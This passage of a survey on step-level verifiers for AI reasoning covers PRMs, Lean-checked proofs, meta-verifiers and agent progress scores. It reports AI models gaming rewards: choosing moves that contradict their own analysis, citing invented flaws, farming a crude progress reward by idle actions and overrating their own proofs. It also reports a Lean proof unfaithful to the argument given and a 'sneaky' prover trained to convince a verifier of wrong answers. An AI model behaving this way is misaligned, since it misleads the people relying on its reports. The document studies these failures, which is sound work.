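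In 2023, step labels were the main way to teach a model to judge reasoning steps. A good reasoning model can now do this when asked, so the labels mainly help to make a smaller or faster verifier.

### Doing without labels altogether

Monte Carlo labelling still needs correct final answers. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM without those answers or step labels. Their method uses the probability that a language model assigns to each possible next piece of text. To test the guess that step 3 contains the first error, they put a plus sign after steps 1 and 2 and a minus sign after step 3. They then multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to those three signs, and choose the guess with the highest product.

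Applied to one solution at a time, this method is just another way of having a model judge steps, and it averaged 37.2 on ProcessBench. Gadetsky and colleagues improved it by putting many labelled solutions into a single text, so that each serves as an example for the next. They trained a PRM to guess labels that score well together. The joint score can become very high when every solution has the same label, because the model is then just continuing a pattern, so they had to add a correction.

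The finished PRM averaged 48.4, compared with 40.1 for the Qwen team's Monte Carlo PRM, although it is twice the size. It scored well below PRMs trained on human or filtered labels. Its best-of-8 score of 60.1% was within the narrow range of the supervised PRMs, but that test barely separates good PRMs from bad ones.

The method draws out judgements the underlying model can already make, so if that model consistently accepts some invalid move, the training won't correct it. An answer key at least provides an outside check. Step labels also still help a lot in finding errors. Gan and colleagues' verifier beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by 4.2% on the MATH part of ProcessBench, but the Qwen model, which had many more step labels, was still stronger overall.

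### False alarms add up

An F1 in the eighties on ProcessBench may not be good enough for longer solutions, because most ProcessBench solutions have fewer than ten steps. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and these errors are independent, it flags 45% of correct 30-step solutions (1 − 0.98³⁰). To keep that share below 5%, it could wrongly reject only about one correct step in 600.

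The published results imply false-alarm rates in this range. The larger Qwen2.5-Math-PRM accepted 78.8% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions, which average 7.4 steps. If its false alarms are independent, it wrongly flags about 3.2% of steps and would flag 62% of correct 30-step solutions to similar problems. For o1-mini, which accepted 91.7%, the same calculation gives 1.2% of steps and 30% of solutions. In practice, false alarms probably cluster, since a verifier that misjudges one step is more likely to misjudge the next, and this would lower the share of solutions flagged.

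A verifier's false alarms do the most harm when every step has to pass. They do less harm when the verifier ranks solutions of similar length, because they affect all the solutions and partly cancel out.

As the generator improves, a larger share of the solutions a verifier flags are actually correct. Suppose a verifier flags 45% of correct 30-step solutions and 80% of flawed ones. If half of all solutions are flawed, 36% of the flagged ones are correct. If the generator improves until only 10% of solutions are flawed, that share rises to 84%.

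Repeating the checks helps if the mistakes are random. With three independent checks per step and a majority vote, a 2% false-alarm rate falls to about 0.12%, and the verifier flags only 3.5% of correct 30-step solutions. GenPRM's gain from eight checks suggests that some of its mistakes are random. But a verifier that misjudges a step will often misjudge it again, and majority voting doesn't remove those false alarms.

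## What changes when a program can check each step exactly?

A program can check exactly whether 3 × 12 = 36. When a program can decide whether a step is correct, nobody has to train a verifier on human labels or estimate correctness from how often solutions containing that step reach the right answer. Programs can do this for arithmetic, the rules of a game and proofs in a formal language. They can also run code, but that only shows what the code does on the inputs tested. Each check covers only one narrow property, so a step can pass and still be useless, or prove something other than what people wanted to know.

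### Checking the claims in a trace

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, rewarded models for intermediate claims that a program can check, a method they call verifiable process supervision. The program first has to find the claims, which is hard in free prose, so the researchers began by training each model to imitate 10,000 chess analyses in a fixed format. For each of three candidate moves, an analysis records whether the move captures a piece or gives check, how play might continue and how likely the player is to win. It then gives the best move. The wording is regular enough for simple text-matching rules to pick out every claim.

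The program compares these claims with the rules of chess or with the output of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. A claim about a capture scores 1 or 0. A claimed win rate gets full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's figure, and the credit falls to zero at a difference of 10 points. Another check uses only the trace and tests whether the model chose the move it had given the highest win rate. The reward gives more weight to the kinds of claim the model still gets wrong most often.

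The table shows the results for two models with 8 billion parameters. All the versions first learned the format.

| Model | Further training | Best move found | Average win-rate error | Choice matches own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | None | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Qwen3 | Reward for the move | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| Qwen3 | Rewards for move and claims | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
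| Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | None | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
| Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | Reward for the move | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
| Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | Rewards for move and claims | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

Rewarding the move alone more than doubled accuracy but made the analysis much worse. In more than two thirds of positions, the Llama model then chose a move that didn't match its own analysis. Adding rewards for the claims fixed the analysis but hardly changed how often the models found the best move.

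Some of the error came from missing win rates, each of which the scoring counts as an error of 100 points. A smaller Qwen model, trained only on moves, had an average error of 100 points, probably because it had almost stopped stating win rates in the expected form. Its training didn't reward stating them. Win rates are also a less exact standard than captures, because Stockfish estimates them and its estimates depend on how far ahead it searches.

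The checks added about 3% to the time for each training step, since Kim and colleagues had run Stockfish in advance. Using a language model to score the analyses took about 25% more training time and produced analyses that two other language models rated as worse.

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on grade-school problems, using two versions of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Here the program recalculated each sum and checked that the final answer matched the trace's conclusion.

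| Model | Further training | Right answers | Correct sums | Answer matches conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | None | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3 | Reward for the answer | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3 | Rewards for answer and claims | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3 base model | None | 52.8% | 66.9% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3 base model | Reward for the answer | 72.1% | 61.8% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3 base model | Rewards for answer and claims | 72.2% | 97.4% | 95.8% |

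After training on answers alone, the base model's share of correct sums fell by about five points, but in the main experiment the share rose by two points. The paper's abstract says that this training made the intermediate arithmetic worse, which is true of the base model but not of the main experiment. The match between the answer and the reasoning before it fell in both cases.

Each check mostly improved what it measured. When Kim and colleagues rewarded correct answers and calculations, but not whether the answer matched the conclusion, 90.6% of calculations were right, while the match rate stayed at 81.7%, about where it had started. Neither check would catch the error in the face-mask solution, where a model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", because its calculation, 6 × 2 = 12, and its final answer are both correct.

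### A short proof in Lean

In a formal proof, a program can check the whole argument. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Here is a complete one, which shows that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line is the statement, which assumes "p and q", names that assumption h, and sets "q and p" as the goal. The second line splits the goal into q and p. The third line proves q with the right half of h, and the fourth proves p with the left half. If someone writes `h.left` in the third line, Lean reports an error there, because the left half of h proves p and the current goal is q.

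Commands called *tactics*, such as `apply` and `exact`, give a Lean proof ready-made steps. Lean checks the proof in two stages, which Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta* compares to bookkeeping and auditing. A large program called the *elaborator* translates the tactics into a minimal logical language, and a small one called the *kernel* checks the translation against a few fixed rules. A mistake in the elaborator shouldn't let a false theorem through, because the kernel still has to accept the result.

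The kernel itself can have bugs. Programmers have therefore written versions of it in several programming languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

A valid step may still leave a goal that can't be proved. Suppose the assumption is q and the goal is "p or q", so proving either half would be enough. The tactic `left` commits the proof to the left half. Lean accepts it, but the remaining goal is p, which does not follow from q. The tactic `right` would have worked because it leaves q, which is already assumed. The kernel does not evaluate which tactic is better.

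Even successful projects can prove theorems they don't need. In 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the agents proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof. The other 800 were also correct.

### Is it better to check steps or whole proofs?

Lean's error messages provide step labels without human labellers or sampled continuations. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) used these labels to train two 7-billion-parameter models. Every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later tactics score −0.1.

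Kim and Yun then subtract the model's success rate on that theorem. If three of eight attempts succeed, the rate is 0.375, and the scores become:

| Tactic | Score after subtraction |
|---|---|
| In a successful proof | +0.625 |
| In a failed proof, before the first error | −0.425 |
| In a failed proof, from the first error on | −0.475 |

Sound steps in a failed proof still get a negative score, so a model can't earn credit by adding valid but useless tactics. But the gap between sound and faulty steps is only 0.05, compared with more than a point between successful and failed proofs. Training on these scores alone therefore teaches the model mostly which whole proofs succeeded. The step labels probably matter most when every attempt fails, because whole-proof rewards are then identical and give the model nothing to learn from. The step scores still separate good beginnings from bad ones.

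Kim and Yun tested the models on competition problems (MiniF2F) and undergraduate mathematics (ProofNet). The table gives the share of theorems that each model proved within 64 attempts.

| Further training | STP, MiniF2F | STP, ProofNet | DeepSeek-Prover, MiniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 19.1% | 57.2% | 17.7% |
| Whole-proof reward | 57.9% | 19.0% | 57.4% | 17.6% |
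| Step scores | 56.8% | 17.9% | 57.8% | 17.6% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% | 57.8% | 18.5% |

Using both gave the best or joint-best result in three of the four columns, but the gains were small. MiniF2F has 244 test theorems, so the 1.3-point gain over whole-proof rewards, the largest on that test, amounts to about three theorems. Treating every tactic after the first error as faulty helped a little. Without that rule, the STP model's score on MiniF2F fell from 59.2% to 58.2%.

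Perfectly accurate labels helped less than one might expect, possibly because they show whether a step is valid but not whether it brings the prover closer to a proof. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) tried to reward progress directly by comparing the number of open goals before and after each tactic, but this did slightly worse than a plain reward for success or failure. Counting goals is a crude measure of progress, since the first tactic in the swap proof is the right move even though it turns one goal into two.

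Lean can also check steps during a search. The model proposes a tactic, Lean runs it, and the search discards the tactic if it fails. Kim and Yun list results for an earlier DeepSeek prover with and without tree search. It proved 48.8% of MiniF2F by writing 64 whole proofs per theorem, and 55.0% with tree search. On ProofNet, tree search raised the share proved from 17.4% to 21.5%. However, the search had a budget of 3,200, and Kim and Yun warn that the two kinds of budget aren't directly comparable. Some of the gain may come from extra computation.

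### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

Every step of a proof can be valid even if the goal is wrong, so checking the steps can't reveal that mistake. Suppose someone wants a Lean proof that 5 is the largest solution of x² = 5x, and writes the goal as "for every real number x, if x² = 5x, then x ≤ 5." This statement is true and Lean will accept a proof of it, but it only rules out solutions larger than 5. A goal ending in x ≤ 6 would be just as provable. The correct goal must also state that 5 is a solution.

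Harder problems leave more room for such mistakes. In a January thread in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), users discussed a claimed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One user, Tomas Skrivan, looked up the formal statement the proof relied on and thought the statement was wrong. He remembered the collection it came from as mostly AI-generated and full of problems.

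A formal statement can also be fine but weaker than its announcement. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, exists mathematically, and described this as part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. After the Lean code came out, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code establishes only "weak existence", which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. Checking the steps would not answer this objection, because it is about the content of the theorem.

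Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has proposed four questions to ask about any proof described as checked in Lean. Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean? Software can do most of the checking for the last three, but the first needs a person who understands the mathematics.

A person checking the result may have very little to read, because only the statement and its definitions have to be legible to a human. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced with Claude in November 2026 is about 17 million lines long, but its statement takes one line and uses a definition that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Xataka reports that the proof passed all four of Buzzard's tests and that one of the kernels took 28 minutes to check it.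 For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic says that people wrote only the one-line goal and Claude agents wrote everything else.

### A correct Lean proof can accompany a wrong argument

Many AI-written papers now come in two versions, one in ordinary language and one in Lean. The Lean code may follow a different argument from the written version, so it doesn't necessarily check the written steps.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a deliberately wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. They gave this argument to ChatGPT and asked for a Lean version that compiles. It returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). That proof is enough for someone who only wants the theorem,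 but it would mislead anyone who took it as evidence for the original argument.

They found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, released in September 2026. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of its input. The closest theorem in the Lean code has a weaker bound that needs five, and its proof uses a different infinite series. In another place, both the bound and the method differ.

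Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code doesn't confirm the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. This worst-case result means that no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, but it doesn't rule out a careful translation of a particular paper.

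### Proofs in ordinary language

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version soon afterwards, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). That is a large share for research mathematics, but it left readers to check more than half of the results themselves.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. None of the three had a Lean proof, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI*. Lean's kernel would have rejected a step that depended on the wrong sign.

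Without checker code, a written proof needs a verifier that can read it. For DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw scores 0. The verifier learned to write an analysis of each proof and then predict its score. Its reward was

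1 − |predicted score − expert score|

The experts labeled whole proofs, so they didn't have to agree on the first wrong step. The verifier checks individual steps in its analysis, where it has to explain why each key step is right or wrong.

This reward doesn't depend on whether the flaws the verifier reports are real. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because of a gap near the end. A verifier that misses the gap, reports a nonexistent error in the second line and gives the proof 0 still gets the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore used experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses to train a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score based on a nonexistent flaw can get no reward.

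The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier had also supplied part of the reward, so some increase was to be expected. An independent count of invented flaws by mathematicians would be stronger evidence.

The second check also makes it possible to read a proof many times without accumulating false objections. Suppose one reading catches a subtle flaw 20% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound proof 2% of the time. If the readings are independent, 64 of them will almost certainly catch the flaw, but they will also raise at least one false objection to 73% of sound proofs. A majority vote among the readings would remove the false objections, but it would also remove the correct one because most readings miss the flaw. Shao and colleagues instead sent each objection to the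 meta-verifier several times and kept it if most of those checks confirmed it.

Shao and colleagues used this procedure to label new proofs. Each proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or 1 if no reading found a genuine flaw. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and they report that in spot checks these labels agreed well with expert judgement.

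The generator had to be trained to assess its own proofs accurately. When asked to write and assess a proof in a single response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. A fatally flawed proof receives 0 if the generator calls it correct, and up to 0.24 if the generator describes the flaw accurately. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1.

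For the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs and read each one 64 times, which is 4,096 readings before the first revision. It then rewrote the best proofs to fix the reported flaws, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 readings. Mathematicians graded the results:

| Competition | Share of points | Problems fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 83.3% | 5 of 6 |
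| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 73.8% | 4 of 6 |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 98.3% | 11 of 12 |

The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. Every proof the experts accepted as a full solution had passed all 64 readings. Seed-Prover, which writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. At that level, then, a trained reader of ordinary proofs supported results as good as an exact checker did.

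In February 2026 eleven mathematicians set a harder test, First Proof, with ten unpublished problems from their own research. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers found that leading public models confidently wrote proofs for all ten, but only two survived expert review. OpenAI entered a stronger internal model and, after consulting experts, thought at least six of its proofs were probably correct. Other mathematicians soon found possible gaps in one of the six. Models have improved enormously since then, but someone who can follow a proof in ordinary language still has to check it, however confident it sounds.

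## What can be checked where no one can say whether a step is correct?

A step in a proof is either valid or invalid, even if an expert needs a week to find out which. In other kinds of work, people may not be able to agree on a label at all. Four invented steps show different reasons for this:

- A software agent looking for a bug writes, "The cache may be out of date, so I'll clear it and run the test again." This is a guess. It can be sensible or foolish, but "valid" and "invalid" don't really apply.
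- A model analysing a contract dispute writes, "Waiting six weeks to complain was unreasonable." Two judges could accept the same facts and the same law and still disagree, because the step rests on judgement.
- A short story opens with a woman locking a letter in a drawer. Whether this is a good opening depends on what the story later does with the letter.
- A medical model writes, "Her kidneys work normally, so the usual dose is safe." A blood test would settle this, but the verifier doesn't have the result.

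Some of these steps are easier to check than others. The kidney claim is either correct or incorrect, and the verifier only needs the blood test to tell which. An editor can judge the locked drawer after reading the whole story. An experienced programmer can say whether clearing the cache was worth trying, even if the cache turns out to be fine. But people can still dispute the legal step when they all know the facts.

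Where no one can say whether a step is correct, researchers have mostly scored something they can specify, such as support from documents, progress on a task or agreement with a court. Yang and colleagues note that learned verification can enrich an existing target but doesn't change where the target comes from. They mention a method for code, Posterior GRPO, that rewards good reasoning only when the finished program is correct, so the reasoning score still depends on checking the program.

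### Is the step supported by the documents?

One way to help a verifier that lacks the facts is to give it documents and ask whether they support the step. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) did this for models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Many of the questions need several searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace.

A language model labelled about 110,000 steps as good or bad under six rules. The rules cover, among other things, whether a search is specific, whether the reasoning uses what the search found, and whether the model tries something new after a failed search. The labeller marks a step as bad by default and may not rely on its own knowledge of the world.

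Checking whether a claim is supported is different from checking whether it is true. If a model finds nothing about the director's birthplace and answers "France" from memory, the answer is bad under the rules even if it is right. A claim copied accurately from a mistaken article could also pass.

The team then had a second language model apply the same rules to a sample of 500 steps.

| Type of step | Steps | Agreement | Agreement corrected for chance (κ) |
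|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 200 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning without a search | 50 | 56% | 0.12 |

The two models barely agreed about reasoning steps. *PRO-Step* attributes this to the fact that judging whether a thought adds useful information is subjective. The sample is small, but PRMs for mathematics mostly judge this kind of step. The disagreement probably did little damage here, because reasoning steps made up only 0.5% of the training data. The high agreement on final answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the labeller's instructions included the right answer.

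A PRM trained on these labels then helped choose which steps the question-answering model should learn from. Averaged over five test sets, the model matched the reference answer exactly on 34.5% of questions, compared with 32.7% when the steps were chosen using only final answers. This small gain depended on how much weight the PRM was given. One of the three weights tried gave 31.4%, which is worse than leaving the PRM out.

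### Did the step move the task forward?

For guesses and exploration, it makes more sense to ask whether a step was worth taking than whether it was correct. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) used this standard for tasks that combine tools such as web search, a calculator and Python. Annotators marked a step correct if it was "a reasonable action towards achieving the final answer", which allows several good ways to proceed. They rewrote each step they rejected, and the model continued from the corrected version.

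The benchmark has 485 tasks and 1,731 step labels. The best of 16 models from 2024 scored 80% at distinguishing the annotators' rewritten steps from the rejected ones, where guessing would score 50%. A model could therefore apply the standard of "reasonable" fairly well, and newer models probably do better.

Nath and colleagues also trained a PRM and an outcome reward model (ORM), with GPT-4o replacing the annotators. Each verifier chose one of 30 attempts at every task. The PRM chose correctly 42.7% of the time, and the ORM 23.9%. With a generator that had already learned from good attempts, the PRM reached 60.3%, but its lead fell from 19 points to 11.

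That lead depends on an unusual scoring rule. Nath and colleagues rated each attempt by its highest step score, so an attempt with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.95 ranks above one with three scores of 0.8. When they used the minimum, average or product instead, accuracy fell from 60.3% to between 23% and 26%, below the ORM's roughly 49%. They explain that an early mistake lowers the minimum and the average even if the model recovers.

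The highest-scoring step also tended to come late in the attempt, and the best PRM had access to what each tool had returned. That PRM's score probably reflects whether the attempt ended well more than whether every step was correct. *AgentPRM* (2025), which scores an agent's actions by promise and progress, uses the last step's score for the whole attempt.

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, estimated progress directly. Their method, DM-PRM, uses an existing model that outputs a probability for the answer to a yes-or-no question. Given a log of the attempt, the model estimates whether each step made progress towards completing the task. They used these scores to train a small agent (1.5 billion parameters) on household chores in a text game and on buying a specified product in a simulated web shop.

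The step scores were added to three training methods. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task and gives every step in an attempt the same credit. GiGPO and GraphGPO already estimate credit for individual steps by comparing attempts that pass through the same situation. The table shows success rates with and without the step scores.

| Training method | Chores, familiar rooms | Chores, new rooms | Web shopping |
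|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% → 90.0% | 63.7% → 92.9% | 59.1% → 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% → 91.3% | 86.6% → 93.5% | 66.1% → 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% → 94.0% | 88.3% → 93.6% | 73.8% → 75.9% |

The gains of more than 20 points on chores and more than 10 on shopping are over GRPO, which does not itself credit individual steps. The scores added between two and seven points over the other two methods. GRPO had the most to gain because early attempts usually failed. In the first round of training on chores, every attempt failed on 9 of the 16 tasks, so the outcomes didn't show which steps had been useful.

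The last line of the log shows whether the attempt succeeded. This could help the scorer judge steps whose value depends on what happens later, but it could also lead the scorer to score each step by the outcome. Fan and colleagues found little sign of that in the household tasks, where an action with no effect got the same score in successful and failed attempts.

Progress is fairly easy to specify in a game with a definite goal. The household question lists what counts (a useful new move) and what doesn't, such as repeating an action or picking up an object the task doesn't need. A cruder definition failed badly. Fan and colleagues tried scoring each step 1 if it was valid, had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier result, and 0 otherwise. The agent learned to look around, check its inventory and examine things. Its success rate in familiar rooms was 11.4%, compared with 37.1% for GRPO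 alone and 72.1% for DM-PRM at the same point in training. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gaps are large.

Sensible scores can also teach the wrong lesson. DM-PRM turns a step's score into credit by comparing it with the other steps taken on the same task:

credit = (step's score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

An untrained shopping agent mostly buys the wrong products. Suppose its purchases score 0.2 on average, its searches 0.7 and all its steps 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If each step is rewarded by how many standard deviations it scores above or below the overall average, a typical search gets +0.8 and a typical purchase −1.2. So the agent learns to browse and buy less, although it can't succeed without buying something. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each shopping step only with steps of the same kind. A purchase that scores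 0.4 then gets +0.8, because it is better than the average purchase.

The same scorer worked in both settings, but each needed its own question, and shopping also needed its own comparison and weight. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports another gain on household tasks, from 73.9% to 85.8% after one round of training with a PRM. That PRM was trained on the agent's own attempts at those tasks, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

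### Who decides when a step rests on judgement?

A court case ends in a ruling, which gives researchers something to compare a model's reasoning with. In *LegalReasoner*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected 58,130 Hong Kong cases and gave each reasoning step three scores. Correctness measures whether the step fits the facts and follows proper legal logic, and progressiveness measures whether it moves towards a judgment. GPT-4 assigned both scores by comparing the step with the court's reasoning and decision. Potential is the prefix success probability, where success means reaching the court's actual decision. The lowest of the three scores becomes the step's label.

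This settles disagreements by treating the court as right. If a judge ruled that six weeks was too long to wait before complaining, a well-argued step for the opposite view might score 0.9 for correctness and 0.8 for progressiveness. But it might score only 0.1 for potential, because its continuations lead to a decision other than the judge's, and the step's label would then be 0.1. That label is useful for predicting the ruling, but not for a lawyer who wants to know whether the argument is good enough for an appeal.

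The full system's decision on whether to support the plaintiff's claim matched the court's in 80.3% of the Hong Kong cases, compared with 72.4% for the same 70-billion-parameter model with ordinary fine-tuning. The step verifier may account for only part of the improvement, because the system also identifies the points in dispute and repairs rejected steps, for example by looking up the relevant statute.

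The case descriptions may also have made the task easier. GPT-4 expanded them using the court's reasoning and judgment, so that they contained enough information to reach the same decision. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 and legal experts check that the descriptions didn't reveal the result, but a description written using the ruling can still be slanted towards it.

Medicine has agreed procedures, even where doctors disagree about a particular patient. *FaithMed* (2026) scores steps against the five stages of evidence-based medicine: ask a clear question, acquire evidence, appraise it, apply it and assess the result. It scores each step only on the relevant stages, such as "acquire" for a search, or "appraise" and "apply" for a step taken after evidence arrives. A step earns credit for meeting these criteria better than other steps the model took with similar evidence.

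In the kidney example, such a rubric could reward a model for looking up the blood test before declaring the dose safe. Doctors can probably agree more easily on whether a model followed a good procedure than on whether it chose the best treatment, though a good procedure can still lead to the wrong treatment.

A fixed checklist won't suit every task. *Dynamic and Generalizable Process Reward Modeling* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes the criteria by comparing better and worse answers and listing how they differ. The system arranges the criteria in a tree, from broad to specific, and selects those relevant to each new step. It prefers one version of a step to another only if that version is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, a relation called *Pareto dominance*.

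Suppose three openings for a story get these invented scores:

| Opening | Clarity | Suspense |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 9 |

A beats B, but neither A nor C beats the other. Leaving A and C unranked avoids training the system on a disputed judgment about whether clarity matters more than suspense. The language model still chose the criteria and gave the scores, and two editors might reject both. Yin and colleagues report a leading score on *PRMBENCH*, but that benchmark consists of errors inserted into mathematical solutions, so the score doesn't show that the criteria work for stories.

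### Do step scores transfer between subjects?

If a PRM learned what good reasoning looks like in general, it should also work in subjects missing from its training data. The evidence is mixed at best. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) trained reward models on step labels for mathematics and on final labels for other tasks. These models consistently beat ORMs at choosing answers in mathematics. Outside mathematics, the 9-billion-parameter version beat the ORM at programming but lost to it on graduate-level science, and the 32-billion version did the opposite.

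Training on more subjects helps within those subjects. *VersaPRM* (2025) used synthetic step labels and tested on 14 subjects, including law, health and philosophy, and Lee and colleagues credit this broader training with significant gains. But in *PRO-Step*, both the resulting PRM and the mathematical Qwen2.5-Math-PRM did poorly at choosing among up to 128 attempts at search-based questions. Both got worse as the number of attempts grew, and often did worse than majority voting.

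Kim and colleagues explain that these PRMs judge whether reasoning is coherent without checking it against the documents, so a larger pool of answers gives them more convincing false ones to choose from. Their own PRM did better when it weighted the votes, scoring 46.5 on one set of questions for overlap with the reference answers, compared with 43.9 for plain voting and 43.4 for votes weighted by *VersaPRM*.

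Lee and colleagues compared PRMs and ORMs on tests that included medicine (MedQA) and law (LEXam). Across the non-mathematical tests, the most reliable verifier was an ORM that writes a critique of the whole solution and gives one verdict. A PRM that writes a verdict on each step was not competitive.

They attribute this partly to noisy step labels and partly to how they filtered the training critiques. They kept a critique for the PRM only if its step verdicts matched the labels, and longer solutions have more chances for a mismatch. The filtering left 94,156 critiques for the PRM and 171,780 for the ORM.

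All these tests have known answers, which gave the ORM an accurate target. A legal opinion or a treatment plan may have no such answer, and then an ORM has the same problem as a PRM.

### A clear standard may not be enough

In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) tried step rewards on two tasks where every step has a definite label. The first task is solving price puzzles. In a simplified example, a crab cake costs $17 and two burritos cost $12 less than two crab cakes, so a burrito costs $11. The real puzzles involve 15 prices, many of them irrelevant. The second task is deciding whether a conclusion follows from a set of if-then rules. In about half of the problems in each task, the information given isn't enough to reach the conclusion, and the model should recognise this.

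Training on final answers alone failed on the puzzles. All three models (0.6 to 3 billion parameters) ended up answering "Unknown" every time, which is right for half the problems. The team then tried many kinds of step reward. They divided traces by sentence, line or explicit marker, and either rewarded the reasoning separately from the answer or mixed the two rewards. They scored the reasoning using a language model's judgement, a program that matched the intermediate values, and measures of the model's uncertainty.

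None of these designs gave a useful learning signal for any of the models on either task. Liu and colleagues add that even the plausible signals were highly task-specific and differed greatly between the price puzzles and the logic problems. They describe the failures in a short appendix without scores, so it's hard to tell how close any design came to working. The models were also small.

A program could check each price, so a missing standard can't explain the failure. A weak starting point can't explain it on its own either. The models solved less than 1% of the answerable puzzles before training, but the household agent that Fan and colleagues trained also started low, at 7.6%, and step scores helped it a great deal. One possible reason for the failure is that a correct price doesn't necessarily bring the model closer to the one it needs, just as a valid tactic in Lean doesn't necessarily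 bring a model closer to a proof.

Liu and colleagues had more success without step scores. They put one complete correct trace into each group of attempts, so that the model had a good example to learn from even when all its own attempts failed. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained the most on the puzzles, going from 50% to 99.3%.

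## Can the verifier read the steps?

A verifier can't correctly label a step it can't follow, even when the step has a definite right label. Early studies, such as the one by Lightman and colleagues, reduced this problem by having the generator put each step on its own line. But a line break only shows where a step ends, and a single line can still be too compressed to follow.

Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the solutions of x² − 6x + 7 = 0, and a model writes only, "By Vieta's formulas, the sum is 6." A reader who knows the formulas can accept this at once, but anyone else has to solve the equation. A longer version would work out both solutions, 3 + √2 and 3 − √2, and add them. More readers can check that version, but it takes longer, so a hurried expert may prefer the short one. Readability therefore depends on the reader's time as well as their knowledge, and researchers have to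 say which reader they mean.

### Training a model to convince a weaker one

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to answer grade-school problems with solutions that a much smaller model could check. They then tested whether people also found those solutions easier to check.

In their *prover-verifier game*, the large model is the prover and the small one is the verifier. Depending on its instructions, the prover is either "helpful" and tries to convince the verifier of a right answer, or "sneaky" and tries to convince it of a wrong one. The verifier should accept the helpful prover's right solutions and reject any wrong solution that a similar prover can produce. The game includes the sneaky role because a clear, confident style doesn't help a verifier if wrong solutions can be written the same way.

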